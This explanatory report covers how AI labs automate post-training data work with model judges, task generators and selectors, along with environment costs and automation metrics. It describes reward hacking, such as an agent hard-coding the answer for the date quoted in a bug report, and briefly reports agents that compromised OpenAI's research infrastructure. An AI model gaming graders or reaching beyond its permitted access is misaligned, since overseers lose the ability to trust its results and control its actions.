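# Automating the data work of AI development: models as judges, data generators and adversarial data selectors

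## The post-training cycle and the jobs people do in it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba build one in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Post-training, which is all the training that comes afterwards, turns the model into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that can work at a computer. Post-training needs material that the web mostly doesn't supply: worked examples, tasks with a way to grade them, and decisions about what to throw out. People have made much of this material by hand or supervised its production. Laboratories now want models to take over this work, so that one model prepares the training data for the next.

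### From predictor to assistant

*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) explains that a language model predicts the next token, a chunk of a word, from the tokens so far, and repeats this step to produce a whole answer. During pretraining, the training software compares each prediction with the token that really came next, then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make that token slightly more likely. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the next token. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal but is awkward to use. If a user asks it a question, it may well continue with more questions, because web pages often do.

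Supervised fine-tuning uses the same method on different text. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict the responses. For an agent, the response can be the full transcript of a solved task, including every command and output. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at laboratories and data startups for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI. They write that a single good transcript is enough to train on, which makes the method practical where good attempts are easy to get and reliable grading is hard. The weakness of fine-tuning is that the model trains only on good work by others, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

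In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores each one, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from a program that checks the answer or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual objective with a reward model as maximising expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model). The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Without a penalty of this kind, a model can learn to score well in ways nobody wanted. Most developers combine reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a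 rapid shift to such hybrids. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned its R1 model on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, applied large-scale reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples drawn largely from the improved model's own output, and then applied reinforcement learning again.

The data used in post-training has changed. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT learned from answers that people wrote and from human preference labels, which record which of two outputs a person thinks is better. Anthropic's Constitutional AI then used AI feedback, in which a model gave some of those labels, and methods such as Self-Instruct had models write the instructions as well. By 2024, the open recipe Tülu 3 started from about a million instruction examples, most of them synthetic. Developers then added tasks that a program can grade, first in mathematics and coding, with OpenAI's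 o1 and DeepSeek R1, and later in office software and on simulated websites. Scale AI told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that over half of its training work now involves reinforcement learning, though it sells such data and has an incentive to exaggerate the trend. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training rises from 5% to 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing between early 2024 and the end of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The later quarters are projections, so the exact shares are less reliable than the direction of the change.

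### An example: the date-parsing task

In an invented example, a small software library reads dates from invoices. It has a setting for countries that write the day first, but a bug makes the code ignore the setting when the day is 12 or lower. It therefore reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March instead of 3 April. The bug went unnoticed because the code still reads dates like 25/04/2026 correctly, since there is no 25th month.

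To turn this into a training task, an engineer needs the four parts that *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists for Terminal-Bench, a standard test of agents that work through a command line. The first is an instruction ("dates from our French supplier come out wrong, please repair the parser"). The second is an environment, here a container (a sealed-off software package) that holds the faulty library and a terminal. The third is a verifier, here a suite of tests. Some tests fail on the faulty code and must pass after the repair, while others already pass and must continue to pass. The fourth is a reference solution, a few lines long, which proves that a repair exists.

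The target model, which the data is meant to improve, makes eight separate attempts, or rollouts. Three pass every test, a pass rate of 37.5%. In some of the five failures, the model writes a special case for the one date quoted in the instruction. In the others, it swaps day and month everywhere, which breaks American dates.

### One round of the cycle

*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that puts an agent in the place of a data team, describes the team's job in four steps. The team runs the model on a benchmark of the relevant work, reads the transcripts, builds new tasks that target the model's failures, and checks each task before delivery. Training the model, measuring it and deciding what to do next complete the cycle.

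Running the model is the easiest part to automate, and scripts already do nearly all of it. An engineer still chooses the benchmark and notices when a crashed container has been recorded as a model failure. A coding agent can take over the work of catching these errors, but choosing the benchmark means deciding what the model should be good at.

Reading the failures is slower. A data engineer or researcher goes through the transcripts and looks for a habit behind the errors. A useful finding describes behaviour that other tasks can also provoke, such as "repairs only the case quoted in the bug report", rather than a single slip such as "got 3 April wrong". The reader could be replaced by a judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs no program can check. *MM-DataLoop* (Peng, Ju and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba study of models that handle images as well as text, uses five tags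 in its diagnosis step, including "hallucination" for content the evidence doesn't support and "reasoning-skip" for a missing intermediate step. Errors that fit no tag go into a log for later review. A short fixed list makes the model's diagnoses easier to act on, but it can also lead the model to give an unusual failure a tag that doesn't fit.

Somebody then has to write tasks that provoke the habit. The model would learn little from another date parser with different variable names, but might learn more from a currency converter whose bug report quotes one amount. Writing such tasks by hand takes people who know the domain, often contractors. The essayist circe, in *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, describes a friend who did this work in mathematics between his university lectures. He posed a question with a single final answer, and a model tried to reconstruct the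 reasoning that leads there. He marked the first wrong line, wrote the correct step and let the model try again, up to three or four times. Other mathematicians had to approve every question. If the model got it right quickly, the platform judged the question too easy and paid nothing. This is a second-hand account of one worker, but it shows how much of the labour goes into finding where the model fails. The model that would replace him is called a data generator, and it writes new tasks, answers or environments. In *Autodata* (2026), an agent drafts material from source documents and revises it until a strong model succeeds on it and a weak one struggles.

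Building the environment and verifier takes more software engineering than subject knowledge. Specialised startups build them, as do older data-labelling companies, the laboratories' own teams and sometimes the makers of the software that the environment imitates. A data generator can also write these parts, and here a program can do some of the checking. *FACET* (2026), a system that generates command-line tasks, runs the verifier in a clean container without a solution, where the reward must be 0, and then in another clean container with the reference solution applied, where it must be 1. If either check fails, the system classifies the defect (instruction, environment, solution or verifier), repairs it and starts over, for at most five rounds.

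For the date-parsing task, those two runs would catch a test suite that passes the faulty library or rejects the correct repair, but they would miss one that also accepts a wrong repair. If the tests for the bug included only 03/04/2026, the untouched code would fail and the reference solution would pass, but so would a patch that hard-codes the answer for that date. Such a patch is an example of reward hacking, which means earning the score through a flaw in the grading. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked robustness against reward hacking first among the qualities of a good environment, and one founder said that checking for it takes many iterations. A person who checks for it well reads the tests and asks how a lazy solver would get past them. A model can also do this work as a checker, examining tasks and graders for faults before anyone relies on them.

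Luo and colleagues explain why data teams filter tasks before training. Customers order, receive and pay for tasks one at a time, but a training run uses a whole batch and returns one score, which doesn't show what each task contributed. Reviewers therefore check that each task works, is new, and is suitably difficult for the target model.

The last condition matters because some widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms, including GRPO, compare attempts at the same task with one another. With three successes in eight rollouts, the average reward on the date-parsing task is 0.375. Each success is 0.625 above the average and each failure 0.375 below it, so training can make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. (GRPO in its standard form also divides by the spread of the scores.) If all eight rollouts had passed, or all eight had failed, every difference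 would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the comparison. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At around 70%, one might drop the task and move on to harder ones. The date-parsing task, at 37.5%, falls between these limits. A task that no rollout passes may also be impossible, so a team that wants to keep it can ask a second person to solve it blind. The adversarial data selector is the model or rule that takes over this sorting by seeking out or keeping the tasks that expose the target model's weaknesses. Judges can assess things that a pass rate doesn't measure, such as whether the instruction is clear.

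Researchers and infrastructure engineers handle the training itself. They choose the mixture of data, launch the run and watch it for trouble. A general coding agent would take over this work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a Spanish-language account of a report that OpenAI published on 18 November, gives the company's own figures: working on their own, agents completed 79% of the assignments to monitor training runs but only 35% of the assignments to launch them.

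The team then measures the new model on benchmarks. A benchmark task can have the same form as a training task, but the model must never train on it, and preferably nobody uses it to guide development either. Peng and colleagues tried 34 data recipes on a small model, and the average score on five benchmarks rose from 57.72 to 63.04. The same benchmarks guided the search, so some of that gain may come from fitting the recipes to the tests. They acknowledge this by presenting the scores only as outcomes within their study. Evaluation engineers keep the benchmarks separate by hand and make sure the test items are correct, and a checker could take on the auditing.

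Research leads make the remaining decisions: whether to keep the new data, and whether to continue with the same weakness or turn to another. OpenAI says that its people still set priorities, assess results and decide what to develop or deploy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), and the company's classification of its coding agents' activity shows that high-level planning remained rare. According to Infobae's account of the November report, OpenAI's post-training researchers credited people with every idea they named for two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers were relying on memory and had some stake in the answer, and one researcher at the company had no confidence that the human lead in ideas would last. None of the four roles (judge, generator, selector, checker) covers these decisions, which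 require an agent that can weigh the results of the whole round.

### Three degrees of automation

This work can be automated to different degrees. At the lowest degree, a model assists a person. For example, an engineer owns the date-parsing task and has a coding agent draft the tests or summarise the eight transcripts. Luo and colleagues describe data production today this way, as a team of people working alongside a coding agent.

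At the second degree, a model does one step by itself and people connect it to the other steps. For example, an engineer could give a generator the finding about quoted cases and get back twenty finished tasks, without looking at how it wrote them. The engineer would still have to find the weakness first and decide afterwards whether to use the tasks in training.

At the third degree, a model runs the round. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests this. An agent receives a description of the target benchmark, some example material, diagnostics of the base model and a budget, nominally 16 hours and $500 of training. It decides what the target model should learn, builds the data, submits it for training, reads the resulting scores and transcripts, and revises its plan or stops. At the end, it picks one of the trained versions before seeing any official result. The agent does not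 control the base model, training software, verifier, scoring rule or choice of benchmarks, which Meng and colleagues set. The cycle is a closed loop if models do every step from finding a weakness to checking the result and no round needs a person, even if people set its boundaries.

Some systems fall between degrees. MM-DataLoop, for example, lies somewhere between the second and the third. It has a cycle of six stages (observe, diagnose, plan, execute, verify, reflect), but its subtitle about closing the loop somewhat overstates the automation. Peng and colleagues report that researchers' decisions shaped the recipes, together with benchmark feedback and a model's proposals.

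Epoch AI's finer scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that a model at AL3 does large chunks of work under close direction, while a model at AL4 completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under a person's supervision. The scale measures how much human direction a piece of work needs, whereas the three degrees describe how much of the round a model covers. A model could therefore reach AL4 on every step of the cycle while a person still carried the results from each step to the next. Anthropic rated 26% of its own AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026 and more than 90% at AL3 or above, with no measured area at AL5.

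## Why human engineers set the pace of data work

A coding agent can draft a training task quickly, but before a model trains on it, someone has to know what good work in the field looks like, build the software the model will work in, get the grading right and check the result. People still do much of this, and a bigger budget speeds them up only so far. The claim that human engineers set the pace is therefore fairly strong for producing new training data, but weaker for AI development as a whole, which also depends on computing power and on the few people who choose what to try next.

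### Where people's time goes

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that software engineers build the environments, but doctors, lawyers and finance professionals describe the work the model should do in them. These experts also write the expected solution, specify how to score an attempt and sometimes grade the model's answers. OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, gives a sense of the effort. It has more than 1,000 tasks, many of which take a person several hours, and the experts who helped create them averaged 14 years of experience. If a typical task takes four hours, just doing each one once would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person.

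Checking other people's work also takes a lot of time. On the platform where circe's friend wrote mathematics questions, half the assignments were reviews of other mathematicians' questions. The platform advertised $50 an hour but paid $25 for reviewing. Someone who split their time evenly between writing and reviewing would have earned $37.50 an hour, and less after counting the unpaid training and the questions that earned nothing.

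Environment building is closer to ordinary software development. In the simplest case, a company hires overseas developers to copy the interface of a website such as DoorDash, and the model practises ordering food on the copy. Kourabi and Patel describe a richer environment that could combine the messaging program Slack, a browser and a code editor, so that the model receives a request for a change halfway through the attempt. Some tools speed up this work. One, from the company HUD, wraps existing software in a container, translates the model's clicks and keystrokes into actions and records what happens. Somebody still has to supply the instruction, starting conditions and success criteria for each task.

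Debugging a verifier is also slow, because reinforcement learning may run hundreds of attempts at a task, giving the model many chances to find a loophole, and each fix to the verifier can introduce a new fault. In the date-parsing example, an engineer could stop the model from hard-coding 3 April by testing thirty other dates. But if the engineer also added a test that looks for a particular function name, that test would reject a correct repair that organises the code differently. Running the tests automatically with and without the reference solution wouldn't reveal this fault, because the reference solution uses the expected name.

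People can read only a small part of what agents produce. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's safety monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most urgent cases to people, or one in 2,000. Safety monitoring isn't data work, but a data team that wants to understand why a model fails also has to rely on samples and summaries.

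Coding tasks are partly an exception, because developers have already left usable material online. SWE-rebench, a benchmark built by an automated process, started with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to software projects) from the code-hosting site GitHub. The process kept those that had a clear problem description and came with tests, among other conditions, and used a language model to work out how to install each project. It then ran the tests before and after each change. Kourabi and Patel report that 21,336 tasks remained, a little under 5%. People had already written the code, tests and bug reports in the course of their normal work, so no one had to write tasks for the benchmark. Medicine and accounting have no comparable archive of work with a test attached to every decision.

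### The market for experts and environments

Most public figures on this market come from analysts, sellers or participants, and few can be checked against financial accounts. Kourabi and Patel, who write for SemiAnalysis, mark many of their estimates with "we believe" and often don't name a source. In January 2026 they put the usual price of a copied website at about $20,000 and wrote that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. At that price, a hundred sites would cost about $2 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size, and the buyer can reuse them for later models.

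They counted more than 35 companies selling environments. Almost all were young firms with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers, and most sold under exclusive contracts. The companies that supply human experts are much larger. Scale AI had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, before Meta absorbed most of it and several other laboratories stopped buying from it. Kourabi and Patel estimate the annualised revenue of Surge, a competitor, at close to $1 billion, while circe gives $1.2 billion for 2024. Neither figure comes from published accounts.

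Buyers organise the work differently. According to the same analysts, Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new seller's first customer. It probably wants competition to push prices down, but managing so many suppliers takes effort, and the analysts believe Anthropic now requires most of them to follow set technical frameworks. OpenAI is thought to use fewer suppliers and spend more overall, and it is building its own human-data team. Google already owns Gmail, Docs and Maps, so it doesn't need to copy them. It has also tightened limits on scraping its products, which makes them harder for other companies to copy.

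Volumes are known in only a few cases. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a comparable total in their accounts of automation from June and September 2026. Even less is known about delivery times. Contracts for experts usually last at least three months, which suggests that laboratories plan this work months ahead but doesn't show how long an order takes to deliver.

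### What a billion dollars buys

In September 2025, Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, by Ryan Greenblatt, considered how much laboratories could reasonably spend on RL environments. Greenblatt guessed that OpenAI would spend around $30 billion that year and Anthropic around $6 billion, and that spending 5% of that on environments would not be crazy. That would be $1.5 billion for OpenAI and $300 million for Anthropic, so the $1 billion in his example fits OpenAI better.

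He then compared three prices. An environment priced at $100 covers roughly one hour of a decent software engineer's time. He also estimated the computing cost of training an agent on a hard, multi-step coding task. One long rollout might cost $0.10 to $1, and training might need 100 to 1,000 of them, so the total is between $10 and $1,000 per task. The first two columns below give his prices and quantities. The other two apply his unit costs to the whole purchase.

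| Price per environment | Number for $1 billion | Engineer time for each | Computing cost of training on all of them once |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 | 10 million | 1 hour | $100 million to $10 billion |
| $1,000 | 1 million | 10 hours | $10 million to $1 billion |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | 100 hours | $1 million to $100 million |

Greenblatt suggests that it could be reasonable to spend the same order of magnitude on building an environment as on the computing to train with it. If a laboratory is about to spend $1,000 on computing for a task, it makes little sense to save $50 by leaving the grader half-tested. By this rule, $10,000 looks high for an environment used for one task in one training run. That price is easier to justify if ten runs can use the environment or if it contains many tasks. A $20,000 website would fit the rule if it supported between 20 and 2,000 hard tasks.

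Labour looks like a bigger obstacle than money. At $100 an hour, each row of the table pays for the same 10 million hours of work, or about 5,000 engineers for a year. If each of the 35 environment companies had 20 employees, the total would be 700. This comparison is crude because it leaves out overseas contractors, the large data firms and the laboratories' own staff. Still, a laboratory that decided to spend the billion dollars now would have to find and train many people before it could use the money well.

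Greenblatt expects engineers to reduce the labour by designing a kind of environment once and producing many similar versions of it. In a closing footnote he guesses that a new class of high-quality environments takes engineers "around a few days (???)", with the question marks in the original. He uses this guess to forecast when models could do most of the work. If one engineer needs three days, a hundred engineers could make about 8,000 classes in a working year, and engineering time would hardly seem scarce. The market price of a copied website, $20,000, suggests a longer job. At $100 an hour it would pay for 25 eight-hour days, although part of the price is the seller's margin and developers abroad may charge less. At 25 days each, a hundred engineers would make only about 1,000 classes a year.

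Neither calculation includes the expert who has to explain what a good tax return or discharge letter looks like, or the reviewer who finds that half the variations teach the same thing. Their work also affects delivery time in a way the price doesn't show. A laboratory can hire ten teams to build ten environments at once, but ten teams can't finish a single three-week environment in two days.

### What laboratories have automated and what waits for people

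Models have taken over coding more completely than any other part of AI development. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reached production and that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given estimates of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code.

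The typical engineer at Anthropic was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more lines don't necessarily mean more useful software. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much output with the model Mythos Preview as without AI. The company expects the real effect was somewhat smaller. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had similar doubts about the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

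After an eightfold increase in code, an engineer who spent five hours a week on review in 2024 would need 40 hours to give each line the same care. Anthropic says that human review has become a new bottleneck. It connects this to Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the parts of a process that haven't become faster limit the speed of the whole.

The limit is easy to calculate if a job has two parts and neither can replace the other. Suppose engineers spend a share *s* of their time on everything except typing code, and every extra line needs the same amount of this other work. Even if typing became instantaneous, output could rise only by a factor of 1/*s*. If the other work takes half their time, output can at most double. For output to rise eightfold, the other work must have taken no more than an eighth of their time. Thomas Kwa uses this kind of reasoning to ask what the eightfold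 figure means for researchers' output, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. If engineers did spend half their time on other work in 2024, something besides typing speed must have changed. Claude may have taken over part of the other work, engineers may check each line less carefully, or much of the new code may be work that nobody would have bothered with before. Some evidence supports the last explanation. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

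Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed code changes before they merge. A test on past changes found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. That is useful because people had missed these bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed about two thirds of them. Data teams face a similar problem, and their errors can be harder to notice. Faulty software often crashes, but a faulty grader can produce a rising training score while the model learns the wrong habit.

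Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. In the index, 26% of the company's research and development was at AL4, the level at which Claude "leads" and a person supervises, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so more than 64% was at AL3 exactly, where a person still makes the decisions and combines the pieces. The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), in which the institute calls its own ratings quite subjective. Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems rate AI-generated work.

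OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the agent's successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An automated classifier estimated the length of each task and judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The figure doesn't measure how long the interventions took, so a ten-second correction counts the same as an hour of debugging.

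Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks its engineers gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. This appears better than OpenAI's result, but the companies count success differently. A Claude judge assessed Anthropic's sessions and counted one as successful only if the user didn't have to correct the model, whereas OpenAI would record a corrected session that ended well as a success with an intervention. Anthropic also sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, and OpenAI by how long they would take a person. All of these figures are self-reported, and they can't be used to rank the companies or to work out how much data work either has automated. OpenAI's classification, for example, puts code and datasets together in one phase, called "Build".

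Some of the waiting for human help has clearly ended. OpenAI says that attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. By mid-August, the research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days per day of human labour. This makes human attention more valuable, since each person now has more agents that may need a decision.

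### Compute and research judgement as rival limits

OpenAI calls computing power another "gating factor" and thinks it may matter more as other obstacles shrink. One episode supports this. On 7 August the company restricted the use of its Astra model because of possible cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it tracked fell by 59.2%, but allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. If a lack of tasks had been holding researchers back, more of the processors would probably have stood idle. But researchers could have been rerunning old environments, and the substitute experiments may have been less valuable.

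An event a few weeks earlier fits the engineering explanation better. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with new restrictions. Hardware sat unused while teams reworked their setups, and reinforcement-learning computing fell sharply. The period also includes a deliberate two-week pause in some training, so engineering delays can't account for the whole fall.

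For a single new task, people's time is usually the larger expense. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees want to see at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At Greenblatt's prices, those rollouts cost between about $6 and $128, while an hour of an engineer's time costs $100. A hard task that takes ten hours to build and debug therefore costs $1,000 in labour, far more than the computing needed to see whether it is too difficult. The gap narrows once training starts, and on Greenblatt's highest estimate the two costs are equal.

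*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a whole with a formula taken from Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. Labour includes work by both people and AI, and R&D compute is the computing that runs experiments. Doubling labour alone raises progress by a factor of about 1.46, doubling computing alone raises it by a factor of about 1.37, and doubling both doubles it. Neither input is a strict bottleneck in this model, because more of one can partly make up for a shortage of the other. The 1/*s* limit rests on the opposite assumption, so under it extra coding speed eventually achieves nothing. Real data work probably falls somewhere in between, because more computing lets a team test more candidate tasks but doesn't replace knowledge of what a competent lawyer would have written.

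Research judgement may also limit the pace, and its effect is harder to separate from that of engineering because the same people often supply both. Anthropic asked models to propose the next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, without showing them what happened later. A Claude judge that was shown the outcome rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had chosen these moments because the researcher's decision could have been better. On another 127 occasions, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. This suggests that models can already help a researcher who has gone wrong, but don't reliably match one who is doing well.

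Anthropic also reports that its staff now have far more ideas, tools and initiatives than they can pursue, which suggests that the ability to choose between ideas is scarcer than the ideas themselves. The company doubts that this shortage will hold progress back for long, because it thinks most advances come from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it.

One of its own experiments shows how closely judgement and data work are related. Agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between a known lower and upper limit. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, though their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring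 rubric. Laboratories buy the same things, worthwhile tasks and ways to grade them, from experts and environment companies. So if judgement is scarce, as the rival explanation holds, some of that scarcity will appear as a shortage of people who can write and check good tasks.

A research lead might take an hour to decide which weakness to work on next, and contractors might then take a month to write the tasks. The contractors would account for nearly all of the hours, but the lead's decision would determine whether the month was wasted. We can't tell from working time alone which of them is the scarcer resource.

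### How little is public

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside examination so far, but it leaves open whether human engineers set the pace. METR saw internal data that outsiders normally can't see and published its main conclusions in November, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This seems to count against the idea that people are holding the work up. It is hard to know how strongly, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The finding is also compatible with people slowing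 progress without stopping it.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration, and attributed 80% of it to AI. Tadepalli replies that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. After he allows for such an increase, AI's share of the acceleration falls to less than half. He infers the increase from Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders can't easily check what the company did.

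Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. Data suppliers have similar reasons to stay silent, because their exclusive contracts are worth less if competitors know what they built. As a result, outsiders know little about how many people write tasks for a frontier model or how long each task waits for one of them.

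## Models as judges

Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt, and experts can't supply that many. One pass through 20,000 medical questions, with 16 attempts at each, produces 320,000 answers. If a doctor spent five minutes on each, the grading would take about 13 years of full-time work. Laboratories therefore give much of it to model judges. In a talk in November 2026, Lambert said that modern environments rely heavily on these judges wherever a program can't check the answer, and that this is one reason reinforcement learning uses so much computing. A judge is far cheaper than a doctor, but the target model also learns from the judge's mistakes.

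### How a judge turns an answer into a reward

Suppose the date-parsing task also requires the agent to write a short note explaining to the accounts department what went wrong. The test suite can check the repair but not the quality of the note. A judge can assess the note, and developers can get a numerical score from the judge in several ways.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads the request and two answers and picks the better one. Developers can use many of these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. They usually train it on the assumption that answer A beats answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give each answer an even chance, and a lead of 2 gives A a chance of about 88%. Developers can also skip the reward model and use the share of comparisons an answer wins as its reward. The judge doesn't need an absolute standard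 for this, but comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons for eight answers and 120 for sixteen.

A single score takes only one call to the judge per note. The judge gives a mark from 1 to 10, and the training software rescales it to between 0 and 1. But the judge has no instructions on what separates a 6 from a 7. If it gives every note a 7, GRPO gets no training signal, just as when every rollout passes.

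A rubric spells out the standard. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from Scale AI, calculate the reward as a weighted average:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, which they phrase as things the answer avoids, get 0.9. A rubric for the note to the accounts department might look like this:

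| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---:|---|
| Explains that the parser ignored the day-first setting | 1.0 | Yes |
| Says which invoices to recheck | 0.7 | No |
| Gives an example of a misread date | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids claiming that the old records are already correct | 0.9 | Yes |

The reward is 2.2 / 2.9, or about 0.76. An empty note would still earn 0.31, because it makes no false claims. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, gives each fault a negative weight and adds that weight's absolute value to the score when the fault is absent, which gives the same result.

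Developers can ask the judge about each criterion separately or give it the whole rubric at once. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, has its judge score one criterion at a time with a whole number from 0 to 4. The software divides this number by 4, so a half-met criterion can earn half the credit. Scoring 16 answers to one question on 20 criteria this way would take 320 calls to the judge. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge all the criteria and asking for one overall mark, which would take 16 calls for the same answers. This did better overall in their tests, but it makes it harder to see which criteria raised the score.

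Judges can also reason before they score. The grading prompt that Mahmoud and colleagues use asks for an explanation and a true-or-false verdict on every criterion. If the model writes the explanation first, that text can influence the verdict. Engineers can also read the explanation when a verdict looks wrong. Generating this text takes compute, so *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a design that needs less. A simple classifier, attached to a judge model with fixed weights, estimates the probability that the answer meets each criterion, and the judge doesn't have to write anything.

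### When a program does the grading

Gunjal and colleagues point out that an ordinary program check is a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1. The difference is that a program, not a model, decides whether the answer meets the criterion. A test suite for the date parser should give the same result every time, and a confident tone in the agent's closing message can't change it. Laboratories therefore prefer programs where they can use them. But program checks work only if there is a correct answer to check against, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) observes.

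The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes grading a model's work with both rules and model judges. Moonshot uses rules for reasoning and agent tasks that have verifiable solutions. Rewards depend on, for example, how far the model's count of objects in an image is from the true number, or how many edits would correct its transcript of a text. For general-purpose tasks, Moonshot uses generative reward models, which are judges that write out an evaluation. It also uses these judges alongside program checks, including for coding and search agents, to assess qualities such as the level of detail and the look of a generated document.

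Combining program checks with rubrics makes sense because a program often checks only the end result, so in mathematics it will accept a correct final number that came from a nonsensical step. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics that penalise such steps. It also cites an experiment in which combining program rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than either alone.

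### From written principles to models that grade themselves

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) had a model compare answers using the same list of written principles for every task. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of conversations for comparing chatbots, and tested whether a strong model could stand in for human raters. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) recounts that in this early work, model judges agreed closely with people but were biased by an answer's position and length, and towards their own writing. Yuan and colleagues at Meta then developed self-rewarding language models (2024), in which one model wrote answers, scored them and trained on the resulting preferences for several rounds.

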